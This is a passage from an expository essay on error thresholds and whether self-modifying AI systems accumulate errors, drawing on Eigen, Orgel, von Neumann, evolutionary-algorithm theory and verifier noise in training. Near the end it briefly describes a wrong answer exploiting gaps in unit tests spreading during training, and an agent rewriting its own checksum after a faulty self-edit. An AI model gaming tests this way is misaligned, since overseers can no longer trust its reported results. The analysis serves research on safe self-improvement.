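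He supported this with a design for a machine that reproduces. Its constructor builds whatever a coded description specifies, its copier duplicates the description without interpreting it, and its controller directs the other two. The controller has the copier duplicate the description of the whole machine, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and then attaches the other copy to the new machine. The offspring can then do the same. If the description also covers an additional part, a random change to that section of the description can give the offspring a new ability that it passes on. A change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

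More complexity helps a lineage get past von Neumann's limit but also brings it closer to Eigen's. Eigen's paradox suggests that the first living things may have faced both limits at once.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, revive the idea of a minimum for AI. They replace the ability to reproduce with introspection, which they define as a system's capacity to simulate its own operation accurately enough to find and correct its faults. They conjecture that attempts at self-improvement accumulate errors and then stall or go backwards below a critical level of this capacity, while each round can bring a real gain above it. They judge that current language models show only partial introspection and fall short of the threshold.

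Zhang and colleagues prove that a program can simulate its own code for a limited number of steps and then modify it. They present the link to a threshold in language models as a conjecture, and their proof does not establish that such a threshold exists or where it would lie. Crossing the threshold would not guarantee improvement, which still depends on how the system evaluates and chooses its changes.

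They write about accumulating errors, but their remedy is greater self-knowledge, whereas the remedy under Eigen's formula is more accurate copying or a shorter sequence. These remedies can conflict, because a machine of von Neumann's type must contain both its working parts and a description of them, so every new function adds to both. Zhang and colleagues observe that this duplication makes such systems especially vulnerable to random damage.

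### Burtsev's reproduction number

Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* asks when an improvement in AI leads to still larger improvements later. The answer depends on a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and adoption, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose one unit of improvement could raise research productivity by 3 per cent, half of this survives, and the same unit makes the next discoveries 1 per cent harder. R is then 0.5 × 3/1, or 1.5. When research is fast compared with the time needed to develop a new model, one extra unit of progress leads to about 1.5 extra units one development cycle later, and about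 2.25 the cycle after that. If only a fifth of the effect survived, R would be 0.6 and the extra progress would shrink with every cycle.

Unlike von Neumann's critical size, this threshold does not lie at any particular level of capability. A system can cross it before anyone notices an acceleration, and can fall back below it as discoveries become harder. Burtsev also finds that laboratories that learn from one another can be above the threshold together even if each would be below it alone.

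In Burtsev's equations, ordinary research continues and capability rises whatever the value of R, even if it is below one. The model has no term for losing an existing ability, so a harmful change can only slow progress, for example by lowering χ. Eigen's threshold concerns the loss that this model leaves out. A laboratory could therefore keep every improvement it makes with a reproduction number below one, or accumulate undetected bugs in its code with a number above one.

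## Errors in the machinery that makes the changes

In Eigen's model the error rate is fixed. A mutant may copy itself less often than the master sequence, but just as accurately. This assumption doesn't hold for self-modification, because earlier changes may have altered the system that makes the next one. An agent that damages its own editing tools must use them for its next edit, so its errors can become more frequent from version to version. The chemist Leslie Orgel described this kind of feedback in 1963, in a theory of why living things age.

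### Orgel's error catastrophe

To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into messenger RNA. A molecular machine called a ribosome then reads the RNA and joins amino acids in the order the RNA specifies. This second step, called translation, is much less accurate than DNA copying. Shcherbakov, Nigri and colleagues (2022), in *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis*, put the error rate at about one in 10,000 for translation and one in 100 million for DNA copying.

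Ribosomes consist partly of protein, so old ribosomes make parts for new ones. Orgel reasoned that a ribosome with a few wrong amino acids might make more mistakes than a sound one, including mistakes in the proteins of new ribosomes. The new ribosomes would be less accurate still, and eventually the cell could no longer make working proteins. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, but it differs from the one in Eigen's model because the genes can stay intact.

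Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked*, give Orgel's formula for the process. In slightly different notation, it is

e(n+1) = a + b × e(n).

Here e(n) is the error rate of the nth round of ribosomes, a is the rate at which flawless ribosomes would make errors, and b measures how strongly errors in one round raise the error rate in the next. If b is below 1, the error rate settles at a/(1 - b). If b is 1 or more, it keeps rising. The table starts from one error per 10,000 amino acids and shows one case where the rate settles and one where it keeps rising.

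| Round | Errors per 10,000, b = 0.5 | Errors per 10,000, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 21 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 171 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 1,312 |

Orgel at first expected errors to keep increasing, but later recognised that the error rate might level off. Even a stable rate can be too high for a cell to survive. With b = 0.99, for example, the rate levels off at 100 times a, which may be fatal.

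Geoffrey Hoffmann in 1974, and Thomas Kirkwood and Robin Holliday in 1975, built more detailed models of translation. Kowald (2015), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, summarises their main result. Ribosomes' error rate settles only if they start above a critical accuracy. Otherwise, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses. Living cells normally operate above that critical accuracy.

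Orgel's formula has no critical accuracy, because the strength of the feedback, b, is the same however many errors there are. A critical accuracy appears if damage makes the feedback stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that e(n+1) = 0.01 + 5 × e(n)². A cell that starts with 10 per cent errors falls to 6 per cent, then 2.8, and settles near 1. A cell that starts with 20 per cent rises to 21, then 23, and passes 75 within five rounds. The dividing line is at about 19 per cent.

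Several things keep the feedback weak in cells. Many wrong amino acids don't affect how a protein works, a badly damaged ribosome may produce nothing at all, and cells break down many faulty proteins. Orgel also suggested that a cell could select for accuracy by rejecting machinery that makes too many errors. But it would have to keep the products of different ribosomes at least partly separate to trace bad proteins to their source.

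### What experiments on cells found

If errors cause more errors as cells age, old cells should make more of them than young ones. Wojtyk and Goldstein (1982), in *Clonal selection in cultured human fibroblasts*, found the opposite. They grew cells from the forearm skin of an 11-year-old boy until the cells almost stopped dividing. At 13 points during this growth, they gave extracts of the cells an artificial messenger made only of the letter U. This messenger codes for a single amino acid, phenylalanine, so they counted how often another, leucine, appeared instead. The error rate fell from 0.27 per cent after 22 doublings to 0.025 per cent after 74.

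Selection seems to explain the fall in the mixed culture's error rate. In 12 cultures that each descended from a single cell, the error rate stayed the same or, in two cases, rose. Wojtyk and Goldstein concluded that the more accurate lineages in the mixed culture had divided more vigorously and crowded out the rest. However, a lineage's error rate did not predict how many times it could divide, which is evidence against errors as the cause of its eventual decline.

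Other tests also gave evidence against Orgel's hypothesis. Jonathan Gallant and colleagues gave *E. coli* the antibiotic streptomycin, which makes ribosomes less accurate. The error rate could settle at 50 times its normal level, and the bacteria grew more slowly but survived. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* lists studies of an enzyme from the livers of old rats and of ribosomes from mouse livers that did not show the expected deterioration. Shcherbakov and colleagues, however, cite two studies in which errors in cultured mammalian cells may have increased with age. Zheng and colleagues add that the older methods could have missed errors in scarce proteins, and that cell extracts may behave differently from living cells.

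More recent experiments have changed the accuracy of translation. Shcherbakov and colleagues altered one amino acid in a ribosomal protein. In human cells, this made ribosomes misread similar instructions 2.3 times as often as normal and run past a stop signal six times as often. Mice with one altered copy of the gene looked normal when young, but from about nine months they began to lose hair, turn grey and develop hunched backs. Of these mice, 24 per cent died prematurely, compared with 3.5 per cent of ordinary mice. Mice with two altered copies died as embryos.

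Translation errors can therefore do serious harm, but the mouse results do not show that errors amplify themselves, because a mutation that raised the error rate to a new, steady level could have the same effect.

The same gap remains in yeast. Zheng and colleagues compared 235 strains and found no overall relation between translation accuracy and lifespan, but among the longest-lived tenth, the more accurate strains tended to live longer. They had predicted this pattern because they expected most strains to die of other causes before translation errors mattered. Replacing one gene with another strain's version cut errors by about 8 per cent and lengthened life by about 9 per cent. The effect disappeared when a drug blocked the compartment in which yeast breaks down waste, so the gene may help to clear away faulty proteins instead of preventing them. The experiment did not measure b. In their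 simulations, the researchers set it to 1.5 because a runaway requires a value of at least 1.

### Kowald's space probes

Kowald, who works on ageing, used Orgel's idea to explain why nobody has found an alien probe in our solar system. A self-replicating probe would fly to a star, mine an asteroid there and build copies of itself, which would fly on to other stars. Even at a hundredth of the speed of light, such probes could spread through the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age. If just one civilisation had built them long ago, some should have arrived here.

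In Kowald's model, a probe's quality falls by 5 per cent with each generation, so after n generations it is

S = 0.95^n.

A worse probe takes longer to build the next one. The time in years is

T = 425/(S - 0.1),

and replication stops when S drops to 0.1. The first generation takes 500 years to build, the twentieth about 1,600 and the fortieth about 15,000. At the forty-fifth, quality falls below 0.1 and the process ends. If stars are 5 light years apart, 45 generations correspond to 225 light years, a distance that the probes never quite reach. The first 100 light years take them 29,000 years, including travel, and the next 100 take another 114,000. Perfect copies would have covered the full 225 in 45,000 years and kept going.

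The model is a special case of Orgel's formula. If d is the quality lost so far, or 1 - S, then

d(n+1) = 0.05 + 0.95 × d(n).

Since b is 0.95, the loss settles at 0.05/(1 - 0.95), which is 1, or total failure, because nothing in the model repairs a probe. If each generation corrected a tenth of the accumulated damage, the loss would settle at about 31 per cent, each new probe would take about 720 years to build, and the expansion would never stop.

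Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe that avoids the catastrophe, but argues that they would have no reason to. Greater accuracy requires more quality checks, more rejected parts and more complicated machines, all of which slow replication. The builders would want results within their own lifetimes, which Kowald guesses would last a few thousand years at most. They would care little about a probe 200 light years away, since even perfect probes would take 40,000 years to get there. They would therefore choose a faster design that eventually fails.

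This is the weakest part of the explanation, because every civilisation would have to make the same choice, and one exception could fill the Galaxy. But the incentive is realistic, since a developer who expects to replace an AI system within months also has little reason to make it stable over hundreds of versions.

Wiley (2011) argued in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that a simple check on a self-replicating probe's instructions could stop any mutant from working. He was replying to Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that no cautious civilisation would build such probes because a mutant might multiply without limit and consume the Galaxy. Ordinary computer memory constantly loses its charge, but the computer restores every bit thousands of times a second with almost no lasting errors. Wiley also noted that filling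 the Galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, replies to Kowald that several layers of error-correcting codes would prevent the catastrophe. But Kowald's errors are in the probe's physical parts. Machines cut, weld and weigh slightly inaccurately while the software stays intact, so protecting the software would not help.

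Ellery's other suggestion, precise measurement and calibration, does address the problem. A probe that checks its parts against measuring tools inherited from its parent also inherits the tools' errors. Checking them instead against something that is the same everywhere, such as the wavelength of a particular kind of light, can keep an error in the parent from reaching the offspring.

Manufacturing can even become more accurate from one generation to the next. Machinists can make a flat metal plate without a flat one to copy. They take three rough plates, compare them in pairs and scrape away the high spots until every pair fits. Two plates could fit because one is domed and the other hollow, but three plates that all fit one another must be flat.

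### Restoring a known message

Software is easier to protect than machine parts because a computer can compare two copies exactly. The usual method is a checksum, a short value that the computer calculates from the whole file. After copying the file, the computer repeats the calculation on the copy, and if the result differs, it discards the copy and makes another. With a common 256-bit checksum, the chance that random damage goes unnoticed is about one in 10^77.

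By Eigen's formula, a one-terabyte file with a twofold advantage over its faulty copies could persist only if fewer than about one bit in 11 trillion were copied wrongly. Checksums allow a far higher raw error rate, because the computer checks the file block by block and recopies any block with a wrong bit before the error reaches the next generation.

A checksum can only detect damage, whereas an error-correcting code adds enough redundant information to repair it too. One such code protects the sequence GACUUGCAAC by arranging it in two rows of five and giving the letters A, C, G and U the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. It then adds up each row and each column and stores the remainders after division by 4 as checks. The table shows the faulty copy GACUUGCGAC beside the checks for the original.

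| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Stored check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | G | A | C | U | U | 1 |
| Row 2 | G | C | G | A | C | 0 |
| Stored check | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | |

The second row of the copy adds up to 6, which leaves a remainder of 2 instead of 0. The third column adds up to 3 instead of 1. The wrong letter must be where that row and column meet. Its value is 2 too high, so the G there should be an A.

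Seven checks for ten letters is a lot, but practical codes need proportionally fewer. Server memory commonly stores 8 extra bits with every 64, enough to correct any one wrong bit and detect any two. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that, for a given rate of random errors, a fixed proportion of redundancy can make the chance of an uncorrected error arbitrarily small if the code works on long enough blocks. Unlike a longer genome in Eigen's model, a longer message therefore does not need more accurate copying.

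Codes protect stored information, but they do not show whether a processor has calculated correctly. In 2021 Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines sometimes gave wrong results without warning. A checksum of a wrong result would match every later copy of it. To catch such errors, a system has to repeat the calculation on different hardware and compare the answers.

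### Computing with unreliable parts

A majority vote among three components can catch such errors. If the components err independently, each 1 per cent of the time, and the votes are always counted correctly, the majority is wrong only 3 × 0.01² - 2 × 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent, of the time. But the component that counts the votes can also fail, and von Neumann allowed for this in his 1956 proof that a reliable computer can be built from unreliable parts.

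Let ε be the chance that the vote counter gives the wrong output, and e the chance that each incoming signal is wrong. After one round of voting, the new error rate is

ε + (1 - 2ε)(3e² - 2e³).

This has the same structure as Orgel's feedback, because the vote counters add new errors to those inherited from the signals. Suppose the signals start with a 10 per cent error rate. If the vote counters fail 1 per cent of the time, successive rounds of voting reduce this to 3.7 per cent, then 1.4, until it settles just above 1. If they fail 20 per cent of the time, the error rate rises to 22 per cent, then 27, then 31, and approaches 50, where the output is no better than a coin toss. The threshold for the vote counters is one failure in six.

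Even below the threshold, the result is never more reliable than the last vote counter. Von Neumann avoided this limit by replacing each wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal and reading the bundle as a whole, so that no single failure could make the answer wrong. The bundles had to be very large. In his example, where each component failed once in 200 operations, a bundle of 1,000 wires still went wrong about 3 per cent of the time, and he needed 10,000 wires to reduce this to less than one in a billion.

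Shared errors weaken voting even when they are rare. If each of three programs is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of these errors come from a misunderstanding all three share, the majority vote fails about 0.12 per cent of the time, compared with 0.03 per cent if all the errors were independent. Adding more programs with the same misunderstanding cannot bring the failure rate below 0.1 per cent.

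### Voting on a million steps

Voting lets language models reliably complete much longer tasks than they otherwise could. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

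The system treated every move in the puzzle as a separate task. For each one, it gave the model the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next move. It kept asking for answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw out answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. It completed the whole puzzle without a mistake.

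A short calculation shows why a lead of three is enough. Suppose the model gets one move in 500 wrong, and that its wrong answers always agree with one another, which is the worst case for voting. Without voting, it would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With voting, the chance that the wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is

1/(1 + 499³),

or about one in 124 million. Over a million moves, the chance of any mistake is less than 1 per cent. A lead of five would be enough for a trillion moves, with a failure rate of about 3 per cent.

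The small steps are essential because if the model had attempted the whole puzzle many times and voted on the complete solutions, practically every solution would have contained errors. Voting also lowers accuracy on any step where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it is right 40 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its success rate to 23 per cent.

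The puzzle suits this method because each move has one correct answer and the researchers supplied the rule for finding it, so the model only had to apply the rule repeatedly without error. Much of the work of self-modification is similar, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears in a large program. But deciding which function to change, and how, takes more than applying a given rule.

### Copying errors and design errors

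Error correction requires an original to restore. A code can change GACUUGCGAC back to GACUUGCAAC because its checks were calculated from the original sequence. Like proofreading in cells, error correction removes both harmful and harmless errors, so it would also undo a beneficial mutation.

Error correction preserves a mistake in a new design as faithfully as an improvement, because a new design has no original to compare it with. In the earlier example, an agent tries to save time by editing itself to read only the first thousand lines of any file. If it calculates a new checksum after the edit, every later copy of the program will match that checksum and overlook bugs further down.

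Some errors fall between the two kinds. If an agent chooses a sensible edit but mistypes a variable name, no earlier file contains the correct version, which exists only as the agent's intention. Independent attempts at the same edit would rarely contain the same slip, so voting can remove it. But if every attempt follows the same bad plan, voting will select a bad edit.

Exact copying therefore solves Eigen's problem for software but not Orgel's, because a flawed designer may produce flawed designs however accurately it copies them. In the earlier example, each new version of a program adds two bugs and programmers fix a tenth of the existing ones, so the number levels off at 20. Now suppose an agent writes the new versions, and bugs in its own code make it work less well. If every 20 existing bugs cause one additional bug per version, the number levels off at 40. If every eight cause one,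 the number grows without limit and passes 800 within a hundred versions.

In Orgel's formula, b is 0.95 in the first case and 1.025 in the second. The threshold lies where existing bugs cause new ones exactly as fast as the programmers can fix them, which in this example means one new bug for every ten existing ones. More accurate copying would not change the threshold, because all of these bugs are design errors.

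## Testing and keeping the previous version

Exact copying cannot remove a design error, but a developer can test each new version and go back to the old one if the new one is worse. Evolutionary algorithms can be used to work out how much protection this gives. These programs search for a good solution by making altered copies of candidate solutions (mutation) and making the next copies from those that score best (selection). The candidates are usually strings of bits and the rules are exact, so mathematicians can prove when selection keeps up with mutation.

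### Algorithms that discard the parents

Much of this research uses two simple test problems. In OneMax, a string's score is the number of 1s it contains. In LeadingOnes, the score is the number of 1s before the first 0. The string 1110111 scores 6 on OneMax but 3 on LeadingOnes. The best solution to both is a string of all 1s.

Mutation usually flips each bit with probability χ/n, where n is the length of the string. A copy then has χ changes on average, and the chance that it has none is about e^(-χ), or 37 per cent when χ is 1. Some algorithms delete the parents after every round, so a candidate can survive only through exact copies of itself. If the best candidate leaves α offspring on average, about α × e^(-χ) of them are exact, and their number grows only if

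α × e^(-χ) > 1, or α > e^χ.

This is Eigen's condition, σQ > 1, with α as the master's advantage and e^(-χ) as the chance of a perfect copy.

In 2010 the computer scientist Per Kristian Lehre proved that when an algorithm falls short of this condition, the time it needs to find the best solution grows exponentially with the length of the string. This is true of every problem on bit strings, unless an enormous number of strings share the top score. At the usual setting of one change per copy, an algorithm falls short if each parent leaves fewer than about 2.72 offspring (Doerr, 2021, *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*).

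*Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (Doerr, 2020) gives a simpler proof that also produces concrete numbers. The proof assigns each candidate a weight that rises steeply as the candidate gets closer to the solution. Below the threshold, mutation destroys weight near the solution faster than selection adds it, so the population's total weight stays small on average. A perfect string would have an enormous weight, so one can appear only very rarely. With 500 bits, one change per copy and two offspring per parent, the search takes more than 13 million tests on average, however large the population. For 1,000 bits, the lower bound is about 17 quadrillion.

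An algorithm below the threshold can still make progress at first. Lehre and Yao (2018), in *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms*, calculated where such an algorithm stalls on LeadingOnes. With 1,000-bit strings, an average of one change per copy and 1.5 offspring for the best candidate, the median candidate settles at about 223 leading 1s and the best at about 405. Eigen's formula for the longest sequence that selection can keep also gives ln(1.5)/0.001, or about 405.

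Lehre and Yao also constructed a problem whose solution lies near such a stalling point, so selection can be too strong as well as too weak. At half a change per copy, the algorithm finds the solution in reasonable time if the best candidate leaves 1.28 offspring. If it leaves slightly fewer, or more than about 1.57, the search takes exponential time.

How many offspring the best candidate leaves depends on the method of selection. In a tournament of two, the algorithm picks two candidates at random and copies the better one, so the best candidate leaves at most two offspring on average. Dang and Lehre (2016), in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*, point out that the limit is then ln(2), or about 0.69 changes per copy. With k candidates in each tournament, the limit is ln(k). *Non-Elitist Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023) calls this limit the "error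 threshold" and describes an algorithm that runs at 95 per cent of it. The choice fits Eigen and Schuster's remark that evolution is fastest just below the threshold.

Other algorithms choose parents in proportion to their scores. This gives the best candidate little advantage over its neighbours, because a string with 500 correct bits scores only 0.2 per cent more than one with 499. Dang, Eremeev and Lehre (2019), in *Runtime Analysis of Fitness-Proportionate Selection on Linear Functions*, proved that such algorithms also take exponential time at more than 0.69 changes per copy. They found that an algorithm can avoid this by mutating far less, with a chance per bit on the order of 1/n². Alternatively, it can rescale the scores to meet Eigen's condition, so that on OneMax each extra point multiplies a candidate's chance of selection by slightly more than e^χ.

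The mutation rate can itself evolve. Suppose that half of all copies receive 0.4 changes on average and the other half 1.13. About 67 per cent of the first group and 32 per cent of the second are exact copies, which is just under half overall, so with tournaments of two the search takes exponential time. If each candidate instead inherits its parent's rate, the lower rate takes over because candidates with the higher rate leave fewer exact copies. Dang and Lehre proved that this can make the search fast on LeadingOnes, provided the inherited rate itself rarely changes. Orgel suggested a similar selection for accuracy in cells.

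Chance can eliminate the best candidate from a small population even when the mutation rate is below the error threshold. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (1998) describes a generalised error threshold that depends on both population size and mutation rate.

### Turing machines that evolve towards the threshold

The strings in these algorithms have a fixed length, but Musso and Feverati (2011) evolved programs that could grow, in *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*. Their programs were Turing machines, very simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, by following a table of instructions. Each instruction specifies what to write, which way to move and which row of the table to use next. The researchers scored each machine by how well the tape it wrote matched the binary digits of pi. In every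 generation they paired off 300 machines at random, made two copies of the better one in each pair and deleted the other. If the two scored the same, they kept both.

Since a winner leaves two copies, the best machines persist only if more than half of their copies escape harmful mutation. Instructions that never run can mutate harmlessly, so only the active ones count. If each part of an instruction mutates with probability p, selection can maintain at most about

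ln(2)/(3p)

active instructions. That is 52 at the second-highest mutation rate they tried, 0.00444, and about 635 at a rate of 0.000364.

In 3,740 runs of 50,000 generations each, machines seldom exceeded the limit. At high mutation rates, the populations reached it early and then almost stopped improving. Machines with higher scores kept appearing, but they soon died out. The best score in any run was 70 out of 125, although a table of 300 instructions would have been enough for a perfect score.

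The populations evolved towards the limit because machines improved mainly by putting more instructions to use, and each added instruction was one more that a mutation could damage. The machines also used instructions wastefully, since those that scored 47 had between 131 and 443 active ones. The experiment supports the fourth premise of the threshold argument, that larger systems have more places where harm can occur. But the limit also depends on inaccurate copying and the deletion of every parent, both of which software developers can avoid.

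### Keeping the best version

An elitist algorithm always keeps the best version found so far. In the simplest one, a parent makes one altered copy, and the copy replaces the parent only if it scores at least as well. If the test is always right, the score never falls, whatever the mutation rate, and a bad copy wastes only one test.

Too much mutation still slows the search. According to Dang and colleagues, Carsten Witt proved that this algorithm needs about (e^χ/χ) × n × ln(n) tests on OneMax. For 500 bits at one change per copy, that is about 8,400 tests, compared with more than 13 million for the algorithm that discards its parents and makes two offspring from each. The table shows how higher mutation rates affect both kinds of algorithm.

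| Average changes per copy | Offspring the best must leave if parents are discarded | Search time if the parent is kept, relative to one change per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 148 | 11 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 810 |

An algorithm that discards its parents can get nearly the same protection by making enough copies. If one parent makes 20 copies with an average of one change each, the chance that none is exact is about one in 10,000.

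Elitism prevents the score from falling but doesn't guarantee that it reaches the maximum. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, mention problems on which a high mutation rate makes the search exponentially long, even though every correct bit raises the score. An elitist algorithm can also get stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that is better than all its near neighbours but not the best overall. Many users of evolutionary algorithms discard parents in the hope of escaping local optima.

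Doerr tested this hope on a version of OneMax with a gap just before the solution. Scores drop inside the gap, so an elitist algorithm can cross it only by flipping all the remaining wrong bits at once. An algorithm that discards its parents could in principle cross in smaller steps, but Doerr proved that for all reasonable settings it is no faster. Discarding parents does help enormously on a problem that Jens Jägersküpper and Tobias Storch designed for the purpose. With n bits, it is guaranteed to take at most on the order of n^25 tests, while the elitist algorithm takes at least n^(n/4). For 1,000 bits, those are about 10^75 and 10^750 tests, and no computer could ever run that many.

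For software, elitism requires little more than the space to store old versions, and checksums keep the stored copies exact. The locked programs in Harris's model, which copy themselves perfectly, play the same role.

### Noisy tests

Elitism works only if the test gives the better version the higher score. Researchers often model an unreliable test as one that flips a random bit of the string with probability p before scoring it. A bad copy may then replace a good parent because the parent scored too low or the copy scored too high.

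Noisy tests bring back a threshold. Stefan Droste showed that the simplest elitist algorithm can solve OneMax efficiently only if p, the probability that a test is noisy, is at most on the order of log(n)/n, where n is the number of bits. Sudholt (2018), in *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise*, proved that the limit for LeadingOnes is much lower, on the order of log(n)/n². With 1,000 bits, and ignoring constant factors, that is one noisy test in 145 for OneMax and one in 145,000 for LeadingOnes. Above these limits, the search time grows faster than any fixed power of n.

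LeadingOnes is so sensitive because one early error keeps every later bit from counting. Suppose a string has 500 leading 1s, but the test flips the third bit and gives the string a score of 2. A copy with an error at the hundredth bit scores 99 and replaces the parent. Until another mutation repairs that bit, the 400 correct bits after it do not affect the score, so selection does not protect them.

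These limits apply to an algorithm that makes one copy at a time and retests the parent every round. Changing either of these makes it far more robust. Antipov and colleagues proved that if the parent makes on the order of log(n) copies per round, the algorithm can solve OneMax even when noise affects a fixed share of all tests. The total number of tests still grows no faster than n × log(n), as it would without noise. In their proof, the test may score a distorted version of a copy. At almost every position, the copy that wins a round matches either its high-scoring distorted version or its parent, so it is rarely much worse than its score.

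Testing the parent again in every round can correct a score that was too high by luck, but every new test is also another chance to misjudge the parent, which may stay in place for hundreds of rounds. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2025) shows that on LeadingOnes, an algorithm that keeps the parent's first score instead can tolerate noise in a fixed share of tests. For a version that flips exactly one bit per copy, the paper's upper bound on the search time rises by only about 36 per cent when noise affects one test in ten.

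A parent with an inflated score can still block good copies. But in this version, at most one of the bits counted in its score can be wrong, and the block ends when a copy corrects that bit.

Qian, Yu and Zhou (2013), in *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments*, had already found that re-testing reduces tolerance to noise on OneMax. They also studied algorithms that re-test but accept a copy only if it beats the parent by a set margin. With a margin of one point, the algorithm tolerated noise in at least 18 per cent of tests, and with two points, in nearly all.

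When scores are noisy, it is not always safe to keep the first one. Antipov and Doerr cite earlier work in which an algorithm modelled on foraging ants almost never found the shortest route through a network with random delays unless it re-tested its best route. Noise can also help a simple algorithm, as on a rugged landscape described by Sudholt, where it gets the algorithm past local optima where it would otherwise get stuck.

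All these results concern random errors. If a test cannot detect a particular fault, it will miss that fault every time, and neither more copies nor more testing will help.

### How selective a test must be

A simple model shows how good a test has to be when most changes do harm. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that 5 per cent of proposed changes improve a system, 50 per cent harm it by the same amount, and the rest make no difference. If the test passes a fraction t of the good changes and a fraction f of the harmful ones, the average effect of a proposal is proportional to

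0.05t - 0.5f.

The system improves only if t is more than ten times f.

| Good changes that pass | Harmful changes that pass | Net effect of 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 20 steps forward |
| 90% | 9% | None |
| 90% | 20% | 55 steps back |
| 50% | 2% | 15 steps forward |

The test in the third row passes 100 harmful changes and only 45 good ones, because harmful changes far outnumber good ones. Its error rates would look respectable in most settings, since it passes nine in ten good changes and stops four in five harmful ones. The stricter test in the last row does far better, even though it rejects half of the good changes.

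A second test can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's, but it adds little if both miss the same faults. If a change must pass two independent tests like the one in the third row, 81 per cent of good changes and 4 per cent of harmful ones get through. The ratio is then about 20, and 1,000 proposals yield about 20 steps forward.

Better proposals make the test less important. The ratio t/f must exceed the total harm in the proposals divided by the total benefit. If the average harmful change did a quarter as much harm as the average beneficial change did good, the required ratio would fall from ten to 2.5. If 30 per cent of changes helped and 20 per cent did harm of the same average size, the system would improve even if it accepted every proposal. The required ratio therefore depends heavily on the source of the changes, and ten is more typical of random mutation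 than of competent design.

Keeping the old version lets the system go back if someone discovers which accepted changes were harmful. Otherwise, it does not change the result.

### Learning from an unreliable checker

Developers also use automatic tests to train language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers that scored above average more likely. For programming questions, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that try the code on particular inputs. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, point out that such tests cover only a limited number of cases and that coverage tends to get worse as problems get harder.

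They asked whether errors by the checker merely slow learning or can reverse it. The answer depends on the difference between two rates,

J = (share of right answers that pass) - (share of wrong answers that pass).

If J is positive, right answers become more common until they dominate. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. If it is zero, training has no consistent effect. As long as J is positive, the checker's errors affect only the speed of learning. Rad and colleagues confirmed this by training a small language model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted marks. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

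In this case right answers need only pass more often than wrong ones, whereas the previous model required a ratio of ten. This requirement does not depend on the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are right, and the checker passes 60 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones. Six right answers and 495 wrong ones pass, so the share of right answers rises from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If only answers that passed were copied into the next round, right answers would be in the majority after 26 rounds.

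The requirements differ because training selects among answers the model already gives, as selection does among existing variants. In the acceptance model, each round introduces new changes, most of them harmful, and those that pass the test become part of the system. Selection has to keep offsetting the harm, much as it does in Eigen's model.

Training of this kind cannot make a right answer more common if the model never gives one. The analysis also uses a single pass rate for all wrong answers. If one kind of wrong answer passed more often than right ones, for example by exploiting a gap in the unit tests, the same reasoning suggests that it would spread even if the checker caught most other mistakes.

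### Losses too small to measure

In a small population, chance outweighs selection on mutations with very small effects. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, has a drift barrier of its own. Suppose it has 500 tasks and a system solves about half of them. The standard error, the typical size of the random error in the score, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/500),

or about 2.2 percentage points. A change that makes the system 0.2 points worse costs it one task in 500 on average, which is far too little to notice. But if 100 such losses go unnoticed, they cost 20 points, and the system solves 30 per cent of the tasks instead of 50.

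When two versions each take a separate test of this kind, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.2 points. The table shows how often a new version would pass if it only had to score higher than the old one, and how often it would pass if it had to score at least 5 points higher.

| True size of the change | Gains that pass | Losses that pass | Gains that pass with a 5-point margin | Losses that pass with a 5-point margin |
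|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 53% | 47% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| 2 points | 74% | 26% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 5 points | 94% | 6% | 50% | 0.08% |

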